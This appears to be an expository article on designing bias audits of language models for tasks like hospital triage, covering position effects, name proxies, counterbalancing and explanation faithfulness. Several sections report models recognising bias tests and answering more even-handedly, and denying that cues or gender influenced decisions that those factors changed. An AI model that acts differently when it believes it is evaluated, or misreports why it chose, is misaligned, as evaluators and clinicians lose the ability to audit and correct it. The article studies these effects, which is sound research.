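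This is good evidence that GPT-4o's successors don't secretly work towards saving Nigerians at Americans' expense. It is less reassuring about triage, because choosing between two patients is much more like answering the original questions than writing an essay is. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did carry over into advice about donations, though less clearly into task performance. Mazeika and colleagues similarly found that when asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave their highest-ranked answer more than 60% of the time. A preference may therefore affect what a model recommends without affecting how hard it works.

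### A model that always picks "A"

The simplest defence against position effects is *counterbalancing*, which means running each pair in both orders and averaging the results. A model that always answers "A" then picks each patient half the time. This average correctly describes how the two patients fare overall, but it makes the model look indifferent between them when it may have a preference.

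Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model that picks the same letter in both orders is usually indifferent between the options and expresses this by repeating the letter. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car, but it always chose the money when they raised the amount to $10,000 and always chose the car when they lowered it to $1,000. When unsure, GPT-4o tends to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B". Treating these answers as ties made the fitted utilities predict other choices better.

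The car example shows that a position effect can coexist with real preferences. A strong enough position effect can hide a moderate preference, so a model that picks by letter isn't necessarily indifferent between the options. Suppose being Black multiplies a patient's odds of being chosen by 2.7. The table shows how often the model picks a Black patient over an identical white one as its preference for "A" grows.

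| Odds of picking "A" between identical patients | Black patient is A | Black patient is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 7.4 to 1 | 95% | 27% | 61% |
| 148 to 1 | 99.8% | 1.8% | 51% |

In the last row, the average is so close to an unbiased model's that an ordinary experiment would miss the difference. Gandhi and Balas's model was far less extreme, choosing Patient A in 76.6% of comparisons. The models in Li and colleagues' nursing study picked Candidate A all 288 times, so they could have had a hidden preference for either sex.

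An experimenter can find a group preference hidden by option order by giving the second-listed patient a growing clinical advantage until the model stops answering "A". Suppose Ms Reed, who is Black, needs a survival chance 2 percentage points higher than Ms Lane's to be chosen when listed second, while Ms Lane, who is white, needs a 6-point advantage. Being listed first is then worth 4 points, and being Black is worth 2. If both women needed 4 points, race would have made no difference. This method takes more questions than a tie-break test, but it works even when the model always answers "A" in a tie.

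Running both orders also doesn't show whether the model favours the letter "A" or the first position. Listing Patient B above Patient A in half the prompts separates the two. A model that favours the letter will still answer "A", while one that favours the first position will switch to "B". Replacing the letters with numbers or colours can also help, though the model may favour some of those labels too.

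Rating scales have a similar problem. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 survey questions and changed only the direction of the answer scale or whether the model replied with a number or the full text. The answers often shifted by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical variation in average human answers between countries. Experimenters who ask for an urgency rating should therefore reverse the scale in half the runs, just as those who ask for a choice should reverse the order of the patients.

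Testing every possible order becomes impractical with longer lists. Two patients can be listed in two orders, but the 15 kidney candidates in the study by Murray and colleagues can be listed in about 1.3 trillion, and the study used three for each kidney. Moving the top name to the bottom each time produces 15 orders that put every candidate in every position once. Each candidate would still follow the same neighbour in 14 of the 15 lists, so it helps to add random shuffles too.

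Repeating the same question more times doesn't replace any of this, and the repeated answers may not be independent. The critic who reran the exchange-rate code found that, with the same prompt, GPT-4o-mini sometimes favoured one option by about 60% to 40% and sometimes the other by about 90% to 10%, and could stay in one of these states for several calls in a row. The paper's lead author did not observe this. Spreading the runs over several days is an easy precaution.

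A balanced experiment averages a model's choices over different option orders, but a hospital's software might always list patients alphabetically. A model that favours the first name would then tend to put Ms Adams ahead of Ms Zhang. Because surnames vary with ancestry, this could create a difference between racial groups even if the experiment found none. To prevent this, the hospital would have to shuffle the list each time, or ask in both orders and choose at random whenever the answers conflict.

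### What a name carries besides race and sex

Researchers often signal race with a name instead of a label, because files contain names and a note that states a patient's race can look odd. But a name also carries other information. Many people called Shirley are old, and many called Madison are young. Wei Chen and Kevin Chen may have the same ancestry, but a reader is more likely to assume that Wei was born abroad or needs an interpreter. Aljohani and colleagues found that the need for an interpreter was enough to raise the urgency levels their Qwen model assigned. Some first names are also much more common in poor families than in rich ones.

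Researchers usually validate names by asking people which race they associate with each name, or by checking how common it is within each group in official records. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) used both methods in *What's in a Name?*, taking first names from surveys of racial perception by the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis and surnames from census data. They collected 100 answers for each combination of 40 names and 42 prompts, or 168,000 in total. The prompts asked for advice involving the named person, such as how much to offer for a car or how likely a candidate was to win an election.

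The models' advice generally disadvantaged names associated with women and racial minorities, most of all those associated with Black women. One cause appeared in GPT-4's answers about houses, where it inferred from a white seller's name that the home was in a more expensive area. Adding a relevant number to the prompt removed most of the gaps, while adding descriptive detail had mixed effects. A triage file that gives a survival chance of 60% may therefore lead to less bias than one that describes the patient as "fairly stable", but this needs testing.

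Salinas and colleagues measured the effect of names, which is not quite the effect of race because names also convey other things. They discuss class, but not age or migration history. Using surveys to validate names can make the class problem worse. If the names that nearly everyone recognises as Black are also more common in poorer families, choosing the most recognisable names selects for poverty as well. The surveys also record people's associations with a name, and a model may associate the name with different traits.

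Using names to signal race can also understate its effect. Suppose being Black raises a patient's chance of being chosen by 10 percentage points, but the model identifies the patient as Black 85% of the time with one name and 5% with the other. Swapping the names would then produce an average gap of 10 × (0.85 − 0.05) = 8 points. If the first name also suggests poverty, and the model favours poor patients by another 3 points, the measured gap is 11. An experimenter who saw only the total could not separate the effect of race from that of poverty.

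With only 40 names, a few unusual ones can distort a group's average, however many answers the researchers collect. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues, 2024) used 320 first names in more than 750,000 prompts about hiring and pay. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B chose candidates with white women's names more often than other candidates. Salinas and colleagues found a different result for sex, and the difference could come from the task, the models or the names.

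These studies are also hard to compare with the newer ones in which models favoured Black patients, because Salinas and colleagues used names and 2024 models, while Gandhi and Balas used explicit labels and a 2025 model. Testing both kinds of cue on one model would show whether the cue or the model explained the difference. A well-designed test would use several names per group and state each patient's age, birthplace, first language and income. If the gap between groups shrank when these facts were included, the names had been acting as proxies for them. A placebo swap like the one Young and Matthews used would provide the baseline.

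### What nationality suggests

"Nigerian" can suggest a shorter life, a poorer family, a worse hospital or a patient with nobody else to turn to, and these inferences support different rankings. A model that maximised years of life might rank Nigerians below Japanese people because life expectancy is much lower in Nigeria, while one that gave priority to the worst off would rank Nigerians higher.

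According to Arctotherium, GPT-4o ranked Nigerians first in the original experiment, followed by Pakistanis, Indians, Brazilians, Chinese, Japanese, Italians, French, Germans, Britons and Americans. This is almost exactly the order of average income, from poorest to richest. Life expectancy at birth fits the ranking badly, since Japan has one of the highest in the world but came in the middle. Age fits little better. The typical Nigerian is about 18 and the typical Japanese person about 49, so a model that assumed average ages might estimate that the Nigerian had more years left. Yet Americans came last, although they are on average about ten years younger than Japanese people.

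Poverty or poor access to care is therefore the most likely explanation, although 11 countries are too few to rule out others. GPT-4o's choices may reflect an assumption that Americans would get treatment anyway, or a preference for people from poorer countries to make up for their disadvantages. Adding "who would otherwise die" to the prompt should have removed the first reason, but the lead author reported that it barely changed the ratios, which makes the second more plausible. Some prioritarians would defend such a preference when a charity decides which country's clinics to fund.

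A preference based on nationality is much harder to defend for two patients in the same hospital, where national averages reveal little about either of them. A fair test of nationality would give both patients the same income, insurance, length of residence and individual prognosis, and vary only their citizenship. A second set of cases would vary income while keeping citizenship fixed. If the model favoured poorer patients but citizenship made no difference, the national ranking would have mostly reflected poverty. If it still favoured the Nigerian citizen when everything else was equal, nationality itself would be the better explanation.

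## How test design can hide a preference

A test can also find no bias in a model that treats groups differently. Suppose the hospital's test finds that Black and white patients get the bed equally often. The model may have noticed that Ms Reed's and Ms Lane's files differ only in race, recognised a bias test, and answered more even-handedly than it otherwise would. It may favour Black patients in some kinds of case and white patients in others, so that the differences cancel out in the average. Or it may treat both groups equally until someone adds a recommendation to the file, and then respond differently depending on which patient the recommendation favours.

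### Four requests and $10,000

Lukk designed FairFund-Bench, published in July 2026, to measure how much the format of a test affects its result. It contains 600 requests for help with medical costs, rent or education. Only a validated name signals each claimant's race and sex. Fourteen models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked requests in groups, and divided $10,000 among the members of a group.

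In the *transparent* groups that varied race, the model received four requests that were identical except for the names. In the *disguised* groups, the requests also had different stories, so the prompt looked more like an ordinary batch of applications. The table shows how the models divided the money, with gaps averaged across the 14 models.

| | Transparent | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Equal splits when race varied (median model) | 100% | 2% |
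| Gap between racial groups | $36 | $121 |
| Equal splits when sex varied (median model) | 100% | 28% |
| Gap between women and men | $25 | $102 |

Grok 4.20 was the clearest exception, splitting the money equally in only about a third of the transparent groups that varied race. Most of the other models nearly always split it equally, so Grok probably accounts for much of the $36.

The stated cause of the need mattered far more than race or sex. People whose trouble had an outside cause, such as a layoff, got $469 more than people who had caused it themselves, such as by quitting a job. People who had caused their own trouble got $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause, such as drinking. Stigmatised claimants who had taken steps to recover got $795 more than those who hadn't, but Grok's bonus of $3,508 inflates that average, and the other 13 models averaged about $590. Models rarely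 split the money equally when only the cause differed, even though those comparisons were just as obvious as the ones for race or sex.

The racial gaps depended on the task. Asian claimants did slightly better than white claimants in single ratings, as described earlier, but came 0.067 places below them in rankings. Black and Hispanic claimants also scored higher than white claimants in single ratings, by 0.09 and 0.06 points. In rankings, Hispanic claimants came 0.044 places below white claimants, which could be due to chance, and Black claimants did not measurably differ from them.

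Some of the dollar gap could be due to chance, because the reported figures average the size of each model's gap and ignore its direction. This keeps opposite biases from cancelling out across models, but it also keeps chance differences from cancelling out. Suppose the amounts vary by about $500 (one standard deviation) for reasons unrelated to race, even after allowing for the story and its place in the list. Over the 120 disguised groups that each model saw, an unbiased model would typically show a gap of $50 or $60. If the amounts varied by $1,000, the gap would be $100 or more, which is most of the reported $121. Equal splits contain no chance differences, so disguising the test would have widened the gap somewhat even if no model had responded to race.

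### From money to beds

A model can divide money equally, but the only equal way to allocate one bed is a lottery. The difference hardly matters if a model would give Reed $2,520 and Lane $2,480, but if it followed the same slight preference when choosing which of them gets a bed, Reed would get it every time. Real patients usually differ medically, though, and those differences could easily outweigh a preference this small. So we can't tell from the dollar gap how many patients would lose a bed because of their race.

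The penalties for self-caused need are also hard to transfer from one setting to another. Most of the models that Hosseini and colleagues tested drew lots when a former smoker and a non-smoker were candidates for a kidney, although a charity's donors might well have favoured the non-smoker. Lukk's main prompts also asked for "funding priority" without defining it. When Lukk told the models to consider who was most deserving, the median gap between need with an outside cause and self-caused need rose from $165 to $381 in a subset of the disguised tests. A hospital's prompt would normally name its criteria, so a result from a prompt that names none is a poor guide to how a model would decide there.

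Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tried a similar comparison in hiring, lending and emergency triage, with five newer models and 40,726 requests. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically clear difference, and the direction of bias did not reverse between rating and ranking. In all three areas, they could rule out a rating advantage as large as Lukk's 0.09 points. Their triage rankings were much less precise, and they could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.232 places. That is more than three times the penalty Lukk found for Asian claimants, so a small penalty in triage remains possible.

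### Recognising the test

Models can recognise an obvious bias test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier prompts and asked what the request had been for. When the candidates differed only in their names, the models described the request as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, compared with 2% for disguised prompts. When the question was multiple-choice, the models chose "fairness test" for 70% of disguised prompts, but also for 74% of placebo prompts, which contained no contrast between groups. The multiple-choice question had evidently suggested the answer.

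Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model is hiding a preference. The same models ranked candidates equally in every transparent comparison of race, and also whenever they differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. A model with no racial preference would do the same. Lukk argues that equal ranking was specific to race and sex, since models didn't do it when the cause of need varied. But many people think the cause of need is relevant to who should get help, and few think a hobby is.

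A stronger test keeps the task the same and changes only whether the model believes it is being evaluated. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt said that the user had a bet with a friend and would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models' estimates shifted towards the side that helped the good cause. Telling the models that the prompt was an evaluation greatly reduced this bias in almost all of them.

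This is good evidence that recognising a test can mask a model's preference, though the preference here was for good causes, not for a racial group. Most of the models also rarely seemed to suspect a test unless told. A hospital could run the same experiment on triage by adding "this is a fairness test" to half its prompts. If the gap between groups shrank with those prompts, an obvious test would be a poor guide to how the model behaves on the ward.

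A model may answer differently on a bias test without recognizing that it is being tested. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) asked six open models to complete sentences about people with features such as long hair or a moustache. The models used "they" more and "he" less when the prompt mentioned gender or looked more like a test question. Gao and Kreiss suggest that the prompts' resemblance to bias tests in the training data could be enough to cause this shift.

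Bare test questions can also make a safeguard seem more effective than it is. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), instructions to avoid bias worked in simple hiring tests but failed when the tests included realistic details, such as a company's name and culture or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups. One possible reason is that models recognize the simple questions as tests. Another is that an order to be selective turns more cases into close decisions, where a slight preference can change the result.

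### Stories that differ and designs that balance them

In a disguised test, the patients' stories differ as well as their race, so in any single prompt the stories might explain the gap. Suppose a model scores pneumonia at 70 and heart failure at 60, and adds 4 points for a Black patient. A Black patient with pneumonia then scores 14 points higher than a white patient with heart failure, and 10 of those points come from the diagnosis.

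Running a second prompt with the diagnoses exchanged solves this problem. In that prompt, the Black patient scores 64 and the white patient 70, a difference of −6. The average of +14 and −6 is +4, which is exactly the effect of race, even though neither prompt compared patients who differed only in race.

With four groups, four stories and four places in the list, trying every combination would take hundreds of prompts. Lukk used a *Graeco-Latin square*, which needs only four:

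| Prompt | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, story 1 | Black, story 2 | Hispanic, story 3 | Asian, story 4 |
| 2 | Black, story 3 | White, story 4 | Asian, story 1 | Hispanic, story 2 |
| 3 | Hispanic, story 4 | Asian, story 3 | White, story 2 | Black, story 1 |
| 4 | Asian, story 2 | Hispanic, story 1 | Black, story 4 | White, story 3 |

Each group appears once with each story and once in each position on the list. A sad story or a tendency to favour the top of the list therefore helps every group equally. Rotating several names within each group reduces the influence of any one name, though it can't remove associations that the names share, such as a link to poverty.

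The objection is strong when names are not balanced across applications. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side experiments, which tested different instructions, Black candidates appeared to score 0.32 points lower because the Black names in that subset happened to have weaker applications. When the researchers compared groups on the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01. They also ran placebo prompts, which varied the stories as usual but took all the names from one group and split them into arbitrary subgroups. Any gap between those subgroups comes from chance or a flaw in the design. A similar placebo for FairFund-Bench would show how much of the $121 is noise.

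Balancing works best when the model gives scores. If the model in the pneumonia example had to name one patient instead, it would pick the one with pneumonia both times, and its 4-point racial preference would never show. A disguised test can hide a small preference in the same way, unless some of the stories are nearly tied. Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings mixed candidates of four quality levels, so a slight preference may rarely have changed the order.

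The average also assumes that race has the same effect in every story. If the model added 4 points for Black patients with pneumonia and subtracted 4 for Black patients with heart failure, the two gaps would be +14 and −14, and the balanced average would be zero.

### A sex preference that averages to zero

The same can happen with age and sex. Suppose the hospital tests its model on 800 pairs, each with a man and a woman who are the same age and equally ill:

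| Patients' age | Pairs | Woman chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 400 | 240 (60%) |
| 70 | 400 | 160 (40%) |
| All | 800 | 400 (50%) |

The model passed with an overall result of exactly 50% because the test had equal numbers of young and old patients. More pairs of the same kind would only make the hospital more confident in that result. Yet sex affects decisions at both ages, and with 400 pairs, neither 60% nor 40% is plausibly due to chance. If four fifths of the hospital's real patients are 70 and the rest are 30, women will get 44% of the beds in such contests.

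In Young and Matthews's tests, GPT-4.1-Nano came close to this. Its female-to-male undertriage ratio was close to 1 overall, but the model favoured women among patients under 45 and men among those aged 65 and over. The way a test signals sex can also hide an effect. Gemini-3-Flash had a ratio of 1.34 when Young and Matthews changed the patient's name and gender together, but 1.00 when they changed only the gender.

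Opposite effects from two wordings of a question can also cancel when averaged. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) compared positive and negative questions about people in ambiguous situations. Scores above zero mean that the answers followed stereotypes. For disability, a small Llama model scored −13.3 on the positive questions and +28.1 on the negative ones. The simple average, 7.4, hides this difference. A triage test could check for such effects by asking who should get the bed in half the prompts and who should go without it in the other half.

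Looking at smaller groups of patients can reveal preferences that cancel out overall, but it also produces false alarms. If the hospital split its 800 pairs into 20 groups of 40, an unbiased model's result in a typical group would still differ from 50% by about 6 points by chance. The hospital should therefore choose a few important divisions, such as age, before looking at the results, or search for patterns in half the data and test them on the other half.

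### The same push in each direction

A model can also be balanced in every subgroup and still respond unequally when someone tries to influence it. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two groups they would prefer to save from death. The groups had one to ten members each and differed in age, sex, wealth, nationality or handedness. The researchers ran each comparison without a cue, then with a cue favouring one group, then with a matching cue favouring the other. The cues included a survey result, the user's own preference, an emotional appeal and three examples of earlier choices. Testing cues in both directions is stricter than changing the wording in one direction, as Gibson and colleagues did with moralised descriptions.

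The cues changed choice rates by an average of 15 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points when the researchers repeated the original questions. Irrelevant sentences about the same groups, such as one saying that one group listened to more jazz, changed most models' choices far less, so the content of the cues mattered.

In 135 combinations of model, group and cue, the model showed no detectable preference without the cue. In 60 of these (44%, or 43% after correcting for the number of tests), it responded significantly more to the cue in one direction than in the other. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast chose men and women about equally often without a cue. Telling it that it was a man made no difference, but telling it that it was a woman made it save the women 99% of the time.

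An even baseline here often means that the model was choosing whichever group had more people. Each group was the larger one equally often, so a model that always saved more people would choose each group 50% of the time. Models picked the larger group in 82% of cases without reasoning and 97% with it. The cues tested whether a remark about one group could outweigh the number of lives, which the baseline could not test.

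Cues had the opposite of their intended effect in 17.7% of the statistically significant cases, and in 75% of those for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. GPT-5.2 originally saved the old in 42% of comparisons with the young. That fell to 26% when the user expressed a preference for saving the old, and to 11% when the user expressed a preference for saving the young.

The models' written reasoning suggests that many of these reversals were attempts to resist discrimination. Some models saved nine Nigerians rather than ten Americans to avoid seeming biased towards Americans. That motive is different from a settled preference for Nigerians, and some people may find it admirable, but the choice means one more person dies. DeepSeek's reasoning sometimes mentioned that a cue might be a test, so recognizing the test may also have affected these results.

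In the triage task, letting models reason first weakened the effect of social pressure, including emotional appeals and user preferences, but more than tripled the effect of the three examples. A hospital that puts sample decisions in its prompt should make sure they don't favour one group.

### Two queues after a disaster

Blandfort and colleagues also ran a small pilot that looked more like hospital work. GPT-5.2, with reasoning off, had to decide which of two queues to treat first after a mass-casualty incident. Patients in one queue had arrived by private ambulance from a residential community, and those in the other had come on foot from a bus terminal. The researchers then added that the chief of emergency medicine preferred one of the two groups.

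| Chief's stated preference | Ambulance patients first | Patients on foot first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 47% |
| Patients on foot | 19% | 81% |
| Ambulance patients | 12% | 88% |

When the chief supported the ambulance patients, the model put the patients on foot first slightly more often than when the chief supported the patients on foot. If the model had followed both kinds of support equally strongly, the chief's support for the ambulance patients would have led it to put them first about 84% of the time. If it had ignored the chief, that figure would have stayed near 53%, so the model was not neutral. A test without the chief's remark would have found almost no preference between the queues.

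The pilot covers one model and one scenario, and the queues differ in more than wealth. People who can walk to a hospital are often less badly hurt than those who come by ambulance, so the preference for people who walk in is harder to defend medically. A cleaner version would give both queues the same injuries and means of arrival, and vary only the neighbourhood.

In a follow-up to the main experiment, the researchers asked GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence them. In 78% of 5,200 answers from cases where a cue had backfired, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice. Only 100 of the 5,200 answers came from DeepSeek, which admitted the influence in 92% of them.

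If a model always denies that a cue influenced its choice, but the cue changes how often it chooses a group, some of those denials must be false. Any single denial may still be true, because the model might have made the same choice without the cue. If the cue raises the group's share from 47% to 88%, at least 41 of every 88 choices for that group depend on it.

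## What models' own explanations can and cannot show

Suppose the hospital's model gives the last bed to Ms Reed and explains that she has the better prognosis. That may be true, and prognosis is an accepted criterion, but the model could still have picked her because she is Black and cited her prognosis afterwards. An explanation is *faithful* if the reasons it gives are the ones that affected the choice. If race decided the choice, the model's explanation is unfaithful even though it is medically sound. An explanation can also be faithful and give a bad reason, such as the patient's race.

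### Swapping the group and comparing the reasons

The hospital can test the explanation by swapping the two patients' races, keeping every clinical fact the same, and asking the model again for a choice and a reason. If the model gives Ms Reed the bed both times and cites her prognosis, the explanation passes the test. If it gives Ms Lane the bed when she is the Black patient, prognosis can't have determined the choice, because neither woman's prognosis changed. If it then cites Ms Lane's greater urgency, it is switching criteria depending on the patient's race.

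In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 100 times whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse, then swapped the genders. The model chose the 54-year-old man 26% of the time and the 54-year-old woman 70% of the time. In its explanations, it often cited age, and skills and character even more often, but never gender. Yet at least 44 of every 70 choices of the older woman depended on the candidates' genders.

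The cited reason can also stay the same while its weight changes. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) shows two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, reasoning that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Someone reading only the rejection would have seen an ordinary financial judgement. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

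Arcuschin and colleagues ran this test on seven models in hiring, lending and university admissions. They called an influence unstated if the model cited it in no more than 30% of the decisions that changed. All the unstated gender effects favoured women, and all the unstated racial and ethnic effects favoured minorities, mostly by 2 to 6 points. Grok 4.1 Fast had few unstated effects because it often mentioned applicants' demographics, sometimes only to call them irrelevant. Even a dismissive mention counts as stating the influence, so a model can do well on this measure and still be biased.

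Swapping the patient's demographic group may change the model's explanation without changing its choice. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the length, tone and hedging of explanations differed between demographic groups in five models. If the model recommends Reed more hesitantly when she is Black, her doctor may overrule the recommendation more often.

### From planted hints to clinical facts

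Turpin and colleagues ran an influential early test of models' explanations in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), they planted hints in the prompts, for example by arranging the answers to the sample questions in a pattern or by attributing an answer to an authority. The hints swayed the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step reasoning never mentioned them. In another task, which Matton and colleagues reused, each question described two people and included weak evidence about both, so the models had something other than a stereotype to cite. Patient files also give models something else to cite, because two real patients nearly always differ in a small clinical detail.

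Newer models that reason at length before answering have improved on this, but from a low starting point. *Lie to Me* describes a comparison in which their explanations were much more faithful than those of ordinary models, though the comparison tested only one kind of hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites 2025 work by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models admitted relying on hints less than 20% of the time.

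Matton and colleagues tested the facts already in each question rather than planted hints. They measured how much changing or removing each fact shifted a model's answers, and how often the model's explanations cited that fact. The correlation between the two is 1 when the explanations cite facts in proportion to their influence. On 30 medical exam questions it was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all with wide margins of error. In one question, a 19-year-old with signs of an eating disorder had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer more than any other fact, but its explanations never mentioned it and always cited her vital signs, which affected the answer much less.

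Neutral answers can come with unfaithful reasons too. Researchers described a rich man and a low-income man, one of whom had asked for help, and asked GPT-4o which was generally incompetent. It almost always answered that it could not tell because the situation was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's incomes, it frequently named the man who had asked for help, though the situation was no less ambiguous. A triage model that calls two patients equal "because they do not differ clinically" might likewise be reacting to the race labels.

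Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six models on 150 medical exam questions. Each model named five clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one at a time. Removing a concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. They conclude that the models mostly cited facts that did not drive their answers.

This goes too far, because a fact can matter without being indispensable. If Reed has both dangerously low oxygen and dangerously low blood pressure, either would justify urgent care, so removing one doesn't change the answer. Redundant clues may also explain why the cited concepts seemed less important when the answer was right (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%), since easy questions tend to contain several clues. Random variation has the opposite effect, making concepts seem more important than they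 are. A model that gives different answers to the same question will sometimes change its answer whatever the researchers remove, and the models' least consistent answers did have the highest scores.

Bolla and colleagues also warn against treating agreement between models as confirmation. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81.2% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. However, a single model's cited concepts overlapped by only 3% to 13% when it answered the same question repeatedly, so the low overlap between models doesn't show that they had different reasons. This inconsistency suggests that a hospital shouldn't infer much from the facts a model cites in a single answer.

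### Whose proposal the model supports

*Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (Liu, Yu and Liu, June 2026) tested whether models detect the influence of gender on their own decisions. Its benchmark contains 3,600 dilemmas, written in Chinese, about work, family, education and citizenship. In each dilemma, two people propose different decisions, each serving a different value, such as security or independence. The researchers made five versions of every dilemma: one with no genders, one with two men, one with two women, and two with a man and a woman, swapping which of them proposes which decision. They presented the two decisions in both orders.

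Seven models made a decision, gave a reason and stated whether gender had influenced them directly, indirectly or not at all. The table covers the dilemmas with one man and one woman. A decision counts as "changed" if swapping the genders reversed the model's choice.

| Model | Decisions changed | Changed decisions that followed the woman | Changed decisions with influence denied |
|---|---|---|---|
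| GPT-4o-mini | 7.4% | 84.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 5.6% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 9.4% | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| GLM4-9B | 5.7% | 85.9% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7% | 68.8% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.9% | 77.6% | 4.9% |

Some of these changes are probably random, like those in the placebo swaps by Young and Matthews, but random changes would not favour the woman so consistently. The overall effect was small. The woman's proposal won between 51.8% and 54.6% of the time. The effect was larger when the stakes were extreme and when the two values were closely related, which suggests that gender mattered most in close decisions.

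The denials are stronger evidence than those in the study of cues by Blandfort and colleagues, where any single denial could have been true. Liu and colleagues used settings that make a model's answers nearly repeatable, and one model gave almost perfectly consistent answers across three runs. When swapping the genders reverses such a model's decision, gender made the difference in that case. Most of the explanations that Liu and colleagues sampled from these cases described the decision as neutral and based on its merits or the values at stake.

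The two Llama models had low denial rates, labelling gender an indirect influence in about 90% of their answers to these changed cases. This does not necessarily show self-knowledge, because a model that cited gender in every case would have a denial rate of zero. Admissions are informative only if a model makes them more often when gender changed the decision than when it did not.

When the researchers asked Qwen3-Max for a decision alone, the share of decisions that changed rose from 5.6% to 7.4%, so asking about gender didn't cause the effect, at least in that model. All seven models are small or have since been superseded, and the dilemmas are not medical, so the percentages are weak evidence of what a current model would do in a hospital.

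### Values that disappear from the answer

A model's written reasoning can also endorse a principle that its answer doesn't follow. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) studied this with 4,941 requests for advice. For each request, a model stated which of ten values its advice should encourage or discourage. It then wrote one reply immediately and another after four steps of reasoning. A second model judged which values each reply supported. The table shows how well the replies matched the stated values in 500 of the cases. A perfect match scores 1, and random labels score about 0.3.

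| Model | Immediate reply | Reply after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |

Reasoning made the match slightly worse in three models and slightly better in Gemini. GPT-4o often discussed achievement, power and stimulation in its reasoning but left them out of its reply. When its reasoning discussed security, the reply usually did too.

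Rakshit and colleagues call this pseudo-deliberation, the appearance of principled reasoning without matching behaviour. But some of it may be ordinary deliberation. A sensible adviser might consider a person's ambition, decide that safety matters more, and not mention ambition again. The distinction is easier to draw in triage, because the answer is a choice between patients. If a model reasons that only survival should count and then picks the patient with the lower chance of survival, readers can see the contradiction without a judge.

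Correcting the final reply worked better than correcting the reasoning. Two rounds of rewriting raised the score of GPT-4o's immediate replies from 0.451 to 0.577, while revising its reasoning raised the score of the replies that followed only from 0.432 to 0.444. The rewriting used the same scoring tool as the evaluation, which favors the rewritten replies, but human judges who did not know which reply was which also preferred them. A hospital should therefore check which patient the model picks as well as the principles it states. In Young and Matthews's emergency cases, requiring written reasoning also reduced all five models' agreement with the nurses' triage levels, by 0.13 to 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

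### What explanations are good for

An unreliable explanation can still help to predict what a model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, including patients with possible heart disease. Other models predicted the answer to the second case from the answer to the first, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

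gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation's gain is the share of prediction errors it removes. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, errors fall from 20% to 14%, a gain of 30%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, so the benefit did not come only from having a plausible argument. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped human readers too.

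The gain was 42.8% for diabetes cases but only 6% for the Moral Machine's car crashes, which are closer to a choice between two equal patients. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, it swerved, again killing the men. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations misled every predictor.

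Models can also describe the weights behind their choices, and a hospital could compare those descriptions with the results of a conjoint experiment. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options such as flats according to random weights that the training examples never stated. The weights the models described correlated at about 0.5 with the weights inferred from their choices. Training the models on accurate descriptions of some weights raised the correlation for others to about 0.75. This is good evidence that models have some access to their own priorities. But the models had no reason to conceal their preferences about flats, whereas their training may discourage them from admitting a racial preference.

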